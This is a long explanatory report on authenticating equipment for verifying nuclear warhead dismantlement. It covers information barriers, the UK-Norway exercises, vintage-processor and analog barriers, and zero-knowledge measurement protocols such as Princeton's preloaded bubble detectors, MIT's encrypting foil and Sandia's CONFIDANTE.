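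A feature that helps one side sometimes makes work for the other. The iris on each gamma detector in the machine of 2000 helped to hide the strength of the source, but it also changed the share of the radiation that reached the detector. Software that estimates plutonium mass from gamma rays has to correct for the opening, and the inspector has to test that correction, because an error in it would be an obvious way to cheat on the mass. Geelhood and colleagues left the host free to use an iris. They thought that the inspector could probably authenticate the one in the 2000 machine with complete documentation, but that omitting it would greatly simplify the system.

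### Checking each stage against the last

Even with an open design, the inspector has to decide what to compare with what. Brotz starts from a list of requirements that both parties have agreed on. The list must be complete, because any function that is not on it is forbidden. At each stage of development, the parties compare the new output with the last one they trust to check that it has all the agreed functions and no others. If it passes, it becomes the trusted reference for the next stage.

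Brotz's example is a printed circuit board. Suppose the requirements call for a board that counts pulses from a detector and lights a lamp when the count exceeds a set number (a function invented here for illustration). An engineer first draws a schematic, a diagram of the components and how they connect. The parties compare it with the requirements and should find a counter, a threshold, a lamp and nothing else. Software then turns the schematic into a netlist, which lists every connection, and the parties compare the netlist with the schematic. Finally, the engineer decides where the components and copper tracks will go on the board, and the parties compare this layout with the netlist. This last comparison should reveal any component added only in the layout, because the trusted netlist does not contain it.

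These are all functional comparisons, which test whether two things do the same job even though they look different. They are necessary when no trusted version exists yet, or when the output can legitimately vary, as when two compilers turn the same source code into different machine code. An exact comparison requires a trusted version, which the new one must match bit for bit. The parties can compare the two in full or compare their hashes. Tolk notes that they can often do a cryptographic check of this kind without opening the sealed enclosure.

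The parties can therefore do the difficult work once, using functional comparison to establish that the machine code does what the source code says. Before each later use, they only need to check that the code in the device exactly matches the trusted copy. They could also skip the intermediate stages and compare a finished machine directly with the requirements, but Brotz expects this to be harder and to leave more uncertainty.

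Exact comparisons can be made very reliable, but functional comparisons are likely to leave some doubt even when they find a match. In 2019, many of the tools for functional comparison were still being researched or did not exist. Brotz lists eight kinds of tool that would be useful for many devices, each shown as an arrow in the table. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits the user can configure after manufacture with a file called a bitfile.

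| Part of the device | Comparisons that need a tool |
|---|---|
| Software | requirements → source code → compiled program |
| FPGA | requirements → hardware description → netlist → bitfile |
| Circuit board | requirements → schematic → layout → finished board |

The choice of programming language may affect how hard it is to compare source code with the compiled program. To investigate this, Norway and the United Kingdom had the software for their barrier written twice, once in Ada, a high-level language that needs a compiler, and once in assembly code, which is much closer to the instructions the processor runs. Both versions did the same mathematical analysis.

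Brotz also proposes a way to score the comparison tools. Sensitivity is the share of faithful outputs that a tool correctly accepts, and specificity is the share of altered outputs that it correctly rejects. To measure specificity, testers could add or remove functions in a trusted netlist, produce board layouts from the altered versions, and see how many the tool detects when it compares them with the original. Low sensitivity would cause false alarms about unaltered equipment, but low specificity would be worse for both sides, since an undetected added function could falsify a result or leak a secret. Brotz suggests that one organisation develop the equipment and another test the inspection tools on it blind, and that both look at the software that chip manufacturers already use to find design errors.

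### Hardware from one side, firmware from the other

Another approach is to let each side supply the modules that matter most to it, in a way that the other side can still trust. Benz and Tolk (2018) proposed this in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*. They thought it could work even for complex programmable parts and might be a major breakthrough.

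Sandia has since developed a specific version, described in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024). It starts from the split in TRIS between a red side for secret data and a black side for the operator. The host provides the red hardware, and the inspector provides the red firmware, the programming that determines what this hardware does. Each party also brings its own black side, so it can read the result on electronics it supplied.

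The secret measurement therefore never enters hardware supplied by the inspector, which makes it much harder for the inspector to hide a transmitter or a memory chip near the data. The inspector wrote the program, so it knows how the machine should calculate the answer. If the host tried to falsify the result on its own display, the inspector would still have the other one.

The red hardware is an FPGA. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023) says this is because an FPGA is flexible enough for the job but has fewer superfluous functions than a microprocessor, so there is less that somebody could exploit. The same hardware can also serve different sensors and measurements, so the parties would not have to work out a new way to certify and authenticate each device.

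Geelhood and colleagues, however, preferred chips that can be programmed only once, because they are harder to change after authentication. Before each use, the parties have to confirm that a reprogrammable chip still contains the agreed firmware. An exact comparison can confirm this only if the chip reports its contents accurately, which the inspector cannot assume because the host supplied the chip.

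Both sides still have to inspect the device when the host supplies the hardware and the inspector supplies the firmware. The host has to read the firmware closely, since a program with access to the secret data could be written to encode some of it in the permitted result. The inspector has to confirm that the hardware runs the firmware as written and feeds it genuine detector signals.

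## What failed or stayed unproven in warhead verification equipment?

No state has yet attempted to verify the dismantlement of another's nuclear weapons under an arms-control agreement (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*). Nobody therefore knows how the equipment would perform against a host trying to cheat or an inspector trying to spy. The published evidence of weaknesses comes from exercises with real devices and seals but no real secrets, and from theoretical papers on what could go wrong.

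Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, judged that after thirty years of research no system had met both conditions for success. The host must not object to measurements on classified items, and the inspector must have high confidence in the results, which might require direct access to the equipment afterwards. The American machine of 2000 met only the first condition.

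| Weakness | Whom it hurts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden functions in complex electronics | Both sides | Argued on paper |
| No realistic objects for tests | Mainly the inspector | Argued on paper, and visible in the choice of test samples |
| No proof that the object is a warhead | Inspector | Seen in an exercise |
| Gaps in custody | Mainly the inspector | Seen in two exercises |
| Little experience with random selection | Whichever side did not supply the device | Argued on paper, with one trial on seals |
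| Joint development tried only in part | Both sides | Seen in two projects |
| Faults that release information | Host | Argued on paper |

### Hidden functions in complex electronics

Engineers can search a device for hidden functions, but proving that there are none is harder. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) call this "exceedingly difficult" for an electronic or software barrier and write that it "may never be satisfactorily proven".

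Vavrek and colleagues were presenting a rival method that relies less on electronics, and Danagoulian also co-wrote the 2026 paper. But specialists in conventional barriers are hardly more optimistic. Benz and Tolk, who both had leading roles in this research, said in 2018 that the problem persisted after about thirty years of work and was harder when the equipment contained programmable parts.

According to Kowitt and colleagues, a barrier is likely to contain chips with millions of components at a scale of about 50 nanometres, much too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Even with a chip's complete design, an inspector may therefore be unable to check that the chip in the device matches it.

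Most barrier projects aimed for simplicity, but Kütt and Glaser found that few achieved it. Geelhood and colleagues warned in 2001 that inspectors generally cannot authenticate operating systems. The Next Generation Attribute Measurement System, which American laboratories presented a few years later, nevertheless ran Windows XP Embedded on its main computer, although the barrier itself used a simple 8-bit controller. Princeton's first barrier, from 2015, ran Linux on an 866-megahertz processor, and parts of its hardware design were proprietary. The UK-Norway Initiative reported in 2010 that its barrier had become more complex and would probably grow more so as the engineers added functions.

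Better comparison tools and a split between host hardware and inspector firmware, as Sandia proposes, would help the parties accept complex chips. Other researchers have tried to avoid using such chips.

### An Apple IIe as an information barrier

Glaser said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the device and controls the building can design "a machine that always gives you a green light". He and Kütt responded with a barrier that runs on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in current processors.

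Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust such a chip. The chip can do so little that hiding a useful extra function in the software would be extremely difficult. It is also implausible that someone in the 1970s built in a weakness that would defeat an information barrier that had not yet been designed, and that nobody has noticed it since. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser think there may be no other microprocessor that is better understood at that level.

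The IBX II prototype is an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s with two new circuit cards. One card powers a standard gamma detector, and the other turns the detector's pulses into numbers. The program, which is about 4,000 bytes long, sorts the gamma rays into twelve energy bands and compares them with a stored template, much as TRIS does. Each measurement records 262,144 gamma rays, which would take two to three minutes at the count rate expected in an inspection.

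Kütt and Glaser tested the prototype on small laboratory sources. Cobalt-60 represented the genuine item, and the same cobalt with a weak caesium-137 source added represented the false one. They measured each arrangement 150 times, and the two sets of results were clearly separate. They chose the pass mark arbitrarily, because the parties to a treaty would have to negotiate it. In a separate comparison, the old computer recorded essentially the same spectrum as a modern detector system.

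These results show that a 1970s processor is fast enough for the job, but not how well the barrier would distinguish a warhead from a careful imitation. As of 2019, nobody had fully authenticated the machine. The most obvious doubt is whether its chip really is an old 6502. The 6502 is still in production, so a party could easily obtain a new one, and the argument from age applies only to old ones. Kütt and Glaser planned to study ways to check the circuit with high-resolution X-ray microscopy, or to establish the age or origin of the parts.

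The argument from age also doesn't apply to the two new cards, which the Princeton team designed for this purpose. Their schematics are public. One card includes a ready-made power supply module, but Kütt and Glaser say it would be straightforward to replace this with separate parts that are easier to inspect. They were also considering replacing memory chips with punched cards, which would make the program easier to see. A punched card could also hold the template, but the host would then have to keep that card secret.

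### A barrier with no processor

Kowitt and colleagues object that a vintage computer still has programmable logic and stored software that somebody has to authenticate. Their barrier, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and tested with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, has neither. It has about 500 ordinary electronic parts, such as resistors, capacitors and transistors, each of which an inspector can X-ray, take apart or test on a bench. The circuit counts neutrons that pass through the object and reach the detector within agreed time windows, and displays the total on a row of lights. The raw detector signal, which might be secret, is present in only 15 parts.

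In the main test, a foil of highly enriched uranium stood in for the genuine item and a plate of depleted uranium for the fake. The circuit compared neutron counts in two windows, one where uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly and one where it does not. The ratio was 0.372 for the genuine item and 0.482 for the fake, a difference of six standard deviations.

Kütt and Glaser's processor uses 8-micrometre technology, so Kowitt and colleagues overstate the case for their circuit when they write that all digital platforms contain components smaller than a micrometre, which nobody can test individually. Their other argument, that the circuit has no program to check, still holds, because even a very simple computer has one. But the lack of a program makes the circuit less flexible, since someone has to adjust or rebuild it by hand before it can measure anything else.

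The paper acknowledges that somebody could still substitute a bad part during manufacture or shipping. It does not specify how the parties would certify the circuit or how often they would have to repeat the process. Nor does it address the detector, its power supply, the cables or the connection to the neutron source, any of which could affect the result. The neutron source was also unstable, with count rates for identical set-ups varying by more than 15 per cent within one day. The six-standard-deviation result uses only the two days without this problem.

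### Testing without a warhead

The natural way to check a measuring device is to test it on a realistic object, but in warhead verification those objects are secret and belong to the host. The host can test a barrier on its own warheads in private, as Sandia did with TRIS at Pantex, but the inspector then has to trust the reported results or rely on tests with substitute objects.

MacArthur and colleagues thought the parties could create calibration standards that the host owns and the inspector trusts, though not easily. They expected a treaty to severely limit on-site testing, and in 2012 they knew of no comprehensive study of which tests a host could allow.

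The published experiments used stand-ins that were much simpler than real warheads. Vavrek and colleagues built their mock warheads from plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic, which stood in for explosives. They used lead plates for the fakes. The uranium in the 2026 experiment was also in simple flat pieces, and Kowitt and colleagues warn that a warhead's more complicated shape could require a different measuring window and lead to more errors.

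After working with cobalt, Britain and Norway moved to plutonium. In autumn 2012 they measured samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear authority, present. The engineers then modified the barrier to make it more accurate, and in 2014 they tested the improved analysis on internationally recognised plutonium standards. From these tests they could estimate how often the lights would be wrong in a laboratory. Both countries still saw a challenge in interpreting a result when the item is unknown and the barrier is in operational use. An inspector who doesn't already know what the item contains has only the light to go on and can't tell whether a red one is a mistake, so a false red could make an honest host look like a cheat.

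The inspector mainly needs to know whether an object is the declared bomb, and even a barrier that makes no mistakes might not show this. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the UK-Norway barrier correctly detected the cobalt that stood in for plutonium all four times it was used. But the UK-Norway Initiative concluded that none of the measures in the exercise could confirm that the object was the declared bomb, which it called the "initialisation problem".

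Testing more attributes would help only if the host declared something about them. For example, the barrier cannot test for a minimum mass if the host hasn't given any indication of the mass. The inspectors also asked for documents on the weapon's history, but these were of limited value without supporting measurements. The usual solution is to make templates from weapons chosen at random on deployed missiles, but the exercise did not try this.

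### Custody in someone else's building

The UK-Norway exercises provide the best practical evidence on chain of custody. In the 2009 exercise, Norwegians played the host, a nuclear-armed state called Torland, and Britons played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. Torland supplied all the equipment for the high-security area, and its staff took the measurements and applied the seals while the inspectors watched. Nobody authenticated the equipment, and both sides pretended that this had been done beforehand.

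The inspectors could recognise their seals by the random pattern of glitter they had added to each one in a clear adhesive. They photographed the pattern and later compared it with a new photograph by switching rapidly between the two. This worked very well, but some seals began to peel off the painted walls, and others were in awkward places to photograph. Vehicles were almost impossible to seal to the inspectors' satisfaction. The inspectors also could not seal the tools that the host had covered to protect secrets, even though the covers might have hidden other things.

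Weak custody also put the host at risk, because inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and some had an opportunity to take measurements unsupervised. The UK-Norway Initiative suggested having different people guard and help the inspectors, but this would require more staff in a building that may limit how many people can enter.

In December 2010, the two countries swapped roles for a stricter exercise at a site of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The planners told the British host team to put security first and to respond to requests rather than offer help. The host allowed up to four inspectors at a time into the storage building, for no more than 75 minutes. The inspectors spent much of that time changing into protective clothing, because the two teams had different ideas of where the "facility" began.

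This exercise also tested random selection, using seals. The inspectors chose two sets from the host's supply and took one away for destructive analysis. The other set went into a clear plastic bag, which the host carried and the inspectors were supposed to keep in sight. According to the UK-Norway Initiative, the selection succeeded, but both sides lost sight of the seals at points before they were used, so the analysis of the first set could no longer guarantee anything about the second. Keeping track of a whole measuring system for weeks would presumably be much harder than keeping track of a bag of seals during a single visit.

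Norway and the United Kingdom concluded in 2015 that access procedures must cover equipment as well as people, from the equipment's arrival to its removal. They described authentication, and the custody that must follow it, as elaborate and time-consuming.

### How much has anyone tried random selection and joint development?

The 2010 trial concerned small, cheap seals. MacArthur and colleagues wrote in 2012 that random selection of complete measuring systems is "often invoked" but that its practicalities are not well understood. Random selection becomes cumbersome and expensive when taken to extremes, and they wanted more research on how much confidence the parties gain for the cost.

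Kowitt and colleagues do give a number for the arrangement in which the inspector supplies n copies and the host takes apart all but two. They put the chance that a malicious substitution escapes detection at

p = 2 / [n(n − 1)]

With ten copies this is 1 in 45, or about 2 per cent. The formula gives the chance that the two remaining copies are both bad if exactly two of the ten were originally bad. If only one was bad, the chance that it remains is 2/n, or 1 in 5. Both figures assume that the host recognises an altered copy when it takes one apart, which is plausible for a circuit of large, simple parts but much less so for one with modern chips.

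Joint development has been tried more seriously, but never completely. MacArthur and colleagues thought the AVNG had only partly demonstrated it. Britain and Norway went further with their barrier, but they are allies, only one of them has warheads, and neither had much reason to deceive the other.

Norway and the United Kingdom stress that their barrier is a research tool and that several factors would make it hard to use in real inspections. At their 2011 workshop in London, delegates from 13 other countries widely accepted that systems both sides could trust still needed major technological development.

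### Faults that release information

A barrier can leak by accident. Shutdown tests, such as those on the AVNG, cover only the failures the designers thought of.

Equipment can leak secret information even when nothing breaks. Researchers at Sandia have worked on a method that compares two objects while the inspector watches the data in real time. Peter Marleau of Sandia told R&D World that if the objects are slightly misaligned, the measurement could reveal their outlines. The inspector only needs to know that the count rate stays constant apart from statistical noise, so the parties could agree to show a narrower measure instead.

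Harmless facts can also become sensitive when combined. After the 2009 exercise, the UK-Norway Initiative advised hosts to consider agreeing to inspectors' requests only "in principle" until they have seen every request. Vavrek and colleagues say the list of attributes may also be sensitive, because it has to describe real warheads.

The more the host holds back to prevent such leaks, the less the inspector learns. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) named the balance between protecting information and providing enough of it as the overarching lesson of joint U.S.-British verification research.

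### Trust mistaken for confidence

At the end of the 2009 exercise, both teams were highly confident that they had met their obligations, "despite obvious weaknesses" in the technology, the procedures and the host's security. In 2010, the inspectors achieved the objectives of their visit but had little confidence in the results.

The two exercises were not a controlled comparison, because the first followed a bomb through its dismantlement and the second was only a familiarisation visit. The planners had also expected the stricter rules to leave the inspectors dissatisfied. But the UK-Norway Initiative attributed much of the difference to the host's behaviour, and concluded that a proactive, cooperative host can increase confidence in the whole regime. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that a US-British exercise in 2010 and 2011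 showed that such confidence is easily disrupted.

Norway and the United Kingdom later worked with King's College London to distinguish trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. They warn that people who get to know each other can mistake trust for confidence. The teams in the 2009 exercise became friendlier over the week, and the inspectors were confident in readings from equipment that nobody had authenticated. How participants feel after an exercise is therefore weak evidence that a device is trustworthy.

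Inspectors need several visits to understand an unfamiliar site, and a room outside the secure area where they can use their own computers. The parties should define their terms and agree on procedures before the inspectors arrive. Verification should also have several layers, because each element may be weak by itself. Norway and the United Kingdom first focused on the technology, but came to think that a device's value depends on the treaty around it, including what the host has declared and where the inspectors may go.

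### "Security theater"

Roger Johnston and Jon Warner tested security devices in the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, they argue that seals and information barriers are at particular risk of becoming "security theater", measures that look secure but do little to stop a malicious adversary.

They set three tasks for an information barrier. It must work reliably, it must not release classified information, and inspectors must be able to believe its results even if the inspected country builds, controls and operates it. They consider the first two solvable but think the third "may not be solvable". In their view, most research has concentrated on the first two. Work on the third has dealt largely with software, encryption and hidden switches, which they do not consider the most likely means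 of attack.

Johnston and Warner estimate the risk using a list of 25 warning signs that they have found to be common in weak security. The list includes urgency, great enthusiasm among the developers, and a lack of scrutiny by people who think like attackers. They judge that 17 of the signs apply or probably will apply to information barriers and 16 to typical nuclear seals, but only 6 to the rule that two people must be present during sensitive nuclear work.

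Johnston and Warner's case against seals is stronger than their case against information barriers, because they had studied hundreds of different seals and found serious flaws in most programmes using them. They report no attack on an actual information barrier. They acknowledge that the score is their own judgement, and some of the signs, such as the task being exceedingly difficult or having already taken a lot of time and money, would count against almost any ambitious project.

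Theatre can also be useful, as Johnston and Warner admit. It can give inspectors a reason to enter a nuclear site, where they may learn a lot from informal observation and conversation. It can fill a gap in negotiations until something better is ready. It does harm when people mistake it for real security or prefer it because it is cheaper and easier.

The random-selection procedure that MacArthur and colleagues proposed in 2012 addresses the third task directly, because the inspector no longer has to accept a single machine on the host's word. Kütt and Glaser's old processor would make the inspector's laboratory examination easier. Both proposals were at an early stage when published, and neither had solved the custody problem.

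Johnston and Warner want sceptical outsiders to look for vulnerabilities early and repeatedly, while designers can still make changes, and they do not think a device's developers should decide whether to use it. The UK-Norway Initiative reached a similar view from experience. Its inspectors wished they had thought about threats and weak points before they started sealing rooms, and the Initiative concluded that its information barrier must ultimately undergo peer review.

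## Can a warhead be checked without recording anything secret?

Every information barrier takes a secret measurement and then has to hide it, even if it runs on a computer as simple as an Apple IIe. In *A zero knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a measurement in which the detectors never record anything secret. They took the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Such proofs can in principle cover any computation, including an AI model's, but here they had to work on a physical object.

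### Marbles in buckets

*Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), a volume of workshop papers from the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, gives an example that uses cups, buckets and marbles. Suppose Anna has two cups that each hold the same number of marbles, up to 100. She wants to prove to Ben that the numbers are equal without revealing the number. If each cup holds 37, she privately puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. Ben decides which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. He finds 100 in both, as he would for any other starting number, so he learns only that the cups matched.

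Now suppose the cups hold 37 and 30. Anna can prepare buckets with 63 and 70, and Ben will miss the cheat if he pairs the 37 with the 63 and the 30 with the 70, because both totals are 100. If he pairs them the other way, he counts 107 and 93. Whatever she puts in the buckets, he has at least an even chance of catching her. Over five rounds, with new buckets and a new choice each time, his chance is at least 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97 per cent.

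A proof has *completeness* if an honest prover passes, and *soundness* if a cheating prover fails. To have both, a warhead test must accept an honest host's genuine items and reject a cheating host's fakes. Radiation counts vary by chance, so a real test can meet each condition only with some probability.

When Anna fails, Ben also learns from the totals of 107 and 93 that her cups differ by seven. The method therefore protects a host's secrets only if the host is honest and makes no mistakes.

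### The Princeton protocol

In the Princeton protocol, neutrons take the place of the marbles. A generator sends a beam through the item towards a set of detectors. Some parts of the item stop more neutrons than others, so the counts would normally form a picture of the interior. The protocol cancels out this picture:

1. Both sides agree on a number, N_max, which is the count each detector would record with nothing in the beam.
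2. The host privately exposes the detectors to neutrons so that each already holds the complement of the count it should record behind a genuine item. If N_max is 1,000 and the expected count is 400, the host preloads 600 (invented figures).
3. The host presents the items, including a reference warhead, and one set of preloaded detectors for each. The inspector chooses at random which set goes with which item.
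4. The operators expose the items to the beam, while each side monitors the neutron output with its own instrument.
5. Both sides read the detectors. If an item matches, every detector shows about N_max, and the image is flat.
6. The inspector picks some of the detectors, which the operators clear and expose again to confirm that they work.

The inspector can also choose the angle of the item and the energy of the neutrons, and can ask for more rounds.

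The host has to hide the noise as well as the average. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If the host preloaded exactly 600 counts every time, only the other 400 would vary, and an inspector with enough readings could work out the 400 from their spread. The preload therefore has to vary by chance too. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so for any expected count N:

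Poisson(N_max − N) + Poisson(N) = Poisson(N_max)

Both the average and the spread are then the same for every genuine item, and the inspector could have predicted them without a measurement.

A cheating host does best by giving its fakes preloads that match them. Suppose all the items except the reference are fakes. The host escapes if the one genuine preload happens to end up with the reference, or if the test misses the mismatch. With n items and a chance β of missing a mismatch, the probability of escape is at most

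1/n + (1 − 1/n)β

For ten items and a β of 10 per cent, this is 19 per cent in one round.

The detectors have no electronics and are glass tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. A neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble that stays in place, and bubbles from the preload look the same as bubbles from the measurement. The workshop paper uses these detectors because a chip could contain hidden functions. Unlike a chip that has measured a warhead, a bubble detector holds nothing secret after a successful match, so both sides can examine it. The neutron generator still needs electronics, but it stores no secret measurements.

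In 2016 physicists at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory tested the method on two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel, arranged in a pattern under an aluminium hood. They used a row of seven bubble detectors preloaded for that pattern. They measured the original pattern and four altered ones ten times each, with a combined N_max of about 1,200 bubbles per detector.

The original pattern gave a flat result, with no more scatter than chance would produce. A reversed pattern, an extra steel cube and a missing steel cube were all obvious. The fourth alteration, an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to detect. A genuine item would deviate that much from a flat result about once in 77 tests, so an inspector who allowed false alarms in 1 per cent of tests would have accepted the fake.

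The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Vavrek and colleagues point out that fast neutrons cannot distinguish between isotopes, so the original method alone cannot tell weapon material from a well-chosen substitute. Other researchers have proposed adding measurements at several neutron energies to reduce this weakness. Princeton University (2016) also listed open questions about how to confirm the reference warhead, how to keep the preloaded detectors trustworthy without revealing their contents, and whether using a neutron beam on a real warhead is safe and practical.

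### What a failed match gives away

*Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes a September 2014 exercise in which a panel of Sandia specialists, joined by MacArthur of Los Alamos, examined the protocol. The panel particularly liked the inspector's last-minute choice, which could work with many kinds of detector and might reduce the need to authenticate the equipment. But they thought the analogy with cryptography "breaks down quickly".

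One difference is that a computer can repeat a cryptographic challenge quickly, whereas Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, expected each neutron measurement to take tens of minutes to hours. Another is that a cryptographic proof is meant to convince only the person who took part in it, but two governments may want to show other countries that they did not fake the result together.

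The panel's main worry was that anything other than a match reveals part of the preload. A slightly misplaced item would produce visible edges in the image. If the beam never came on, the detectors would show the entire preload. Errors too small to notice in one measurement could add up over many. The panel also expected that any verification system would have to be shown to reject false items, but showing this for the proposed system would probably expose secrets.

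The Princeton team had recognised part of this problem. In the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management volume, they describe the leak from a failed match as an extra reason for the host not to cheat. They also acknowledge that an honest host could install the wrong detectors and that the system might need a fail-safe for this.

The Sandia panel suggested reading the detectors without recording their positions. This would remove the picture, but the spread of the counts might still contain information. The host could also check each result before showing it, but the inspector's random choice is less useful if the host can withhold results.

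The reference item is more of a burden here than in a system such as TRIS, because the reference warhead itself has to be present at every inspection, under a chain of custody the inspector trusts. The panel noted that without a trusted reference warhead, all the items could match each other and still be no different from an empty container.

Later designs replace the preloaded tubes. *Real-Time Zero-Knowledge-Protocol Radiography for Warhead Verification* (Goldston, Gläser and colleagues) proposes printing the complement on a transparency and adding the two images optically, so a camera records only the flat sum. *Zero-Knowledge Protocol Imaging for Future Arms Control Treaties* (Gilbert, Fiedler and colleagues, 2024) describes laboratory work with a physical mask applied directly to the imaging screen. A printed complement should be easier to reproduce than hundreds of bubbles, but the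 inspector still can't look at it.

### Scrambling the signal with a foil

Researchers at MIT scramble the measurement instead of cancelling it out. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, 2016) introduced this approach, which hides information with the physical properties of a material rather than with electronics or software.

An X-ray beam passes through the warhead, where each isotope absorbs rays at characteristic energies. The remaining rays strike an "encrypting foil", which contains some of the same isotopes in amounts that only the host knows. The foil absorbs and re-emits rays at those energies, and detectors shielded from the warhead record the re-emitted rays. The more of an isotope the warhead contains, the weaker the signal from the foil. But a weak signal could also mean that the foil contains little of that isotope. The inspector therefore can't work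 out the warhead's composition from the signal alone, but can check whether a reference warhead and a candidate give the same signal with the same foil.

Both sides can look at the recorded spectrum, so the inspector receives more than a yes or no, and Vavrek and colleagues concede that the method is not strictly zero-knowledge. They suggest using a different foil for each viewing angle, or adding plates of warhead materials in unknown amounts so any inference would apply to the warhead and plates together. In their experiment at MIT, they made seven measurements on five uranium and lead stand-ins, and the results indicated that the method could distinguish genuine items from fakes with high confidence. They used a foil but left out the plates, which would have weakened the beam.

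An MIT group later developed a version that uses neutrons. Hecla and Danagoulian (2018), in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, found in simulations that the method detected fakes and revealed nothing about a weapon's isotopes or shape. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) reported an experimental test of its feasibility.

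The inspector wants measurements from several angles, because a fake that matches from one side may not match from another, but each extra angle also reveals more about the host's warhead. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) examines the part of the X-ray method in which the beam passes through the object and a detector records a single number. One number reveals very little about the object's shape, but many can be enough to reconstruct it. The single-number detector is therefore not enough protection if the inspector may repeat the measurement freely. The analysis leaves out the foil, so it doesn't show that the complete method leaks.

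Kowitt and colleagues' processor-free circuit belongs to this line of work. It discards most of the spectrum because they were concerned that a full one contains so much data that proving none of it is secret would be hard. The foil is meant to hide anything the remaining counts might reveal. The experiment shows that the comparison works with a foil in the beam, but not how well a secret foil would protect a warhead, because they published the test foil's thickness and enrichment. They have not yet tested the circuit with plutonium or with fakes that have the right materials in the wrong shape.

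### CONFIDANTE

Sandia's alternative, CONFIDANTE, puts no secret into the instrument. Marleau and Krentz-Wee (2017), in *Investigation into Practical Implementations of a Zero Knowledge Protocol*, objected that nobody can authenticate a preloaded detector because it physically contains sensitive information. They simulated a compromise in which the host shows the inspector a sample of the detector counts without their positions. After enough samples, the inspector could estimate the object's total activity and apparent size.

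CONFIDANTE compares two items by placing them on opposite sides of a single neutron detector, with a rotating mask around it. One half of the mask is the inverse of the other, so wherever it lets neutrons through from one item, it blocks them from the same part of the other. If the items are identical, one might contribute 70 counts and the other 30 at some moment (invented figures). These shares change as the mask turns, but the total stays at 100. If the items differ, the total rises and falls.

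Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* presents this as a middle ground between host and inspector. Marleau and Krentz-Wee thought the inspector might be allowed to operate the instrument and see all the data, because two matching items produce only a steady, random count.

Marleau and Krentz-Wee tested a prototype on two hemispheres of plutonium dioxide at Lawrence Livermore. They measured a match by the Feynman-Y, which is close to zero if the counts vary only by chance. It was 0.018 when both hemispheres faced the same way and 0.229 when one was turned by 90 degrees. When they resampled the data 10,000 times for each arrangement, the two sets of results were reasonably well separated but still overlapped, so no pass mark could give both a high rate of correct matches and a low rate of false ones. They expected longer measurements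 to help.

Imperfect alignment and small differences between genuine items remain problems. Marleau (2025) adds in the *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* that the count rate fluctuates slightly as the edges of the mask pass the detector, which could reveal design information if someone saved the data from many measurements. Vavrek and colleagues noted that nobody had shown the method would reject a fake whose neutron source had a similar shape and strength. Sandia has since built a gamma-ray version, COGNIZANT, which gives the inspector a second kind of radiation to compare.

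The latest procedure replaces the computer with a simple counter and two alarms. The inspectors set agreed minimum and maximum counts, start each measurement, and check whether an alarm has gone off. They do not see the count. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) reported twenty laboratory trials in which the alarm rates agreed with their models. They judged the rates high enough to encourage compliance. The test objects were small radiation sources that moved in circles to imitate rings.

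In August 2025 the Sandia team took both instruments to Pantex and measured two warhead-like assemblies that contained no explosives or electrical parts. These assemblies are the most realistic objects measured in any published test of the three approaches. According to Marleau, the team showed both a match and a mismatch with neutrons and with gamma rays. However, if Pantex could not supply an identical pair, the team planned to create the matching case by combining two measurements of the same assembly. That test would not include the small differences between two real warheads, which are one of the main risks to the method.

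### How much of the equipment problem is left?

| Approach | What the host has to trust | What the inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton | Alignment and neutron dose are accurate, and nobody can read the preload | Detectors work as calibrated, and the reference is genuine |
| MIT | Repeated measurements do not reveal the foil or the warhead | The foil stays the same, the detectors work, and the reference is genuine |
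| CONFIDANTE | Items are well aligned and nearly identical, and the counter reveals only the alarms | The mask and counter work, no other source imitates the item, and the reference is genuine |

All three approaches reduce the threat from hidden functions in electronics, because no computer has to hold a complete secret measurement and work out the answer. The Princeton approach goes furthest, since its detectors have no electronics and the inspector can examine them after a match. But the preload, which the inspector is not allowed to check, still contains the secret before the measurement. Marleau calls the preload and the MIT foil physical information barriers, which seems fair. The inspector's random choice makes it risky for the host to prepare a false preload. Vavrek and colleagues suggest joint custody of the foil, and the inspector can tell from the recorded spectrum which isotopes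 it contains.

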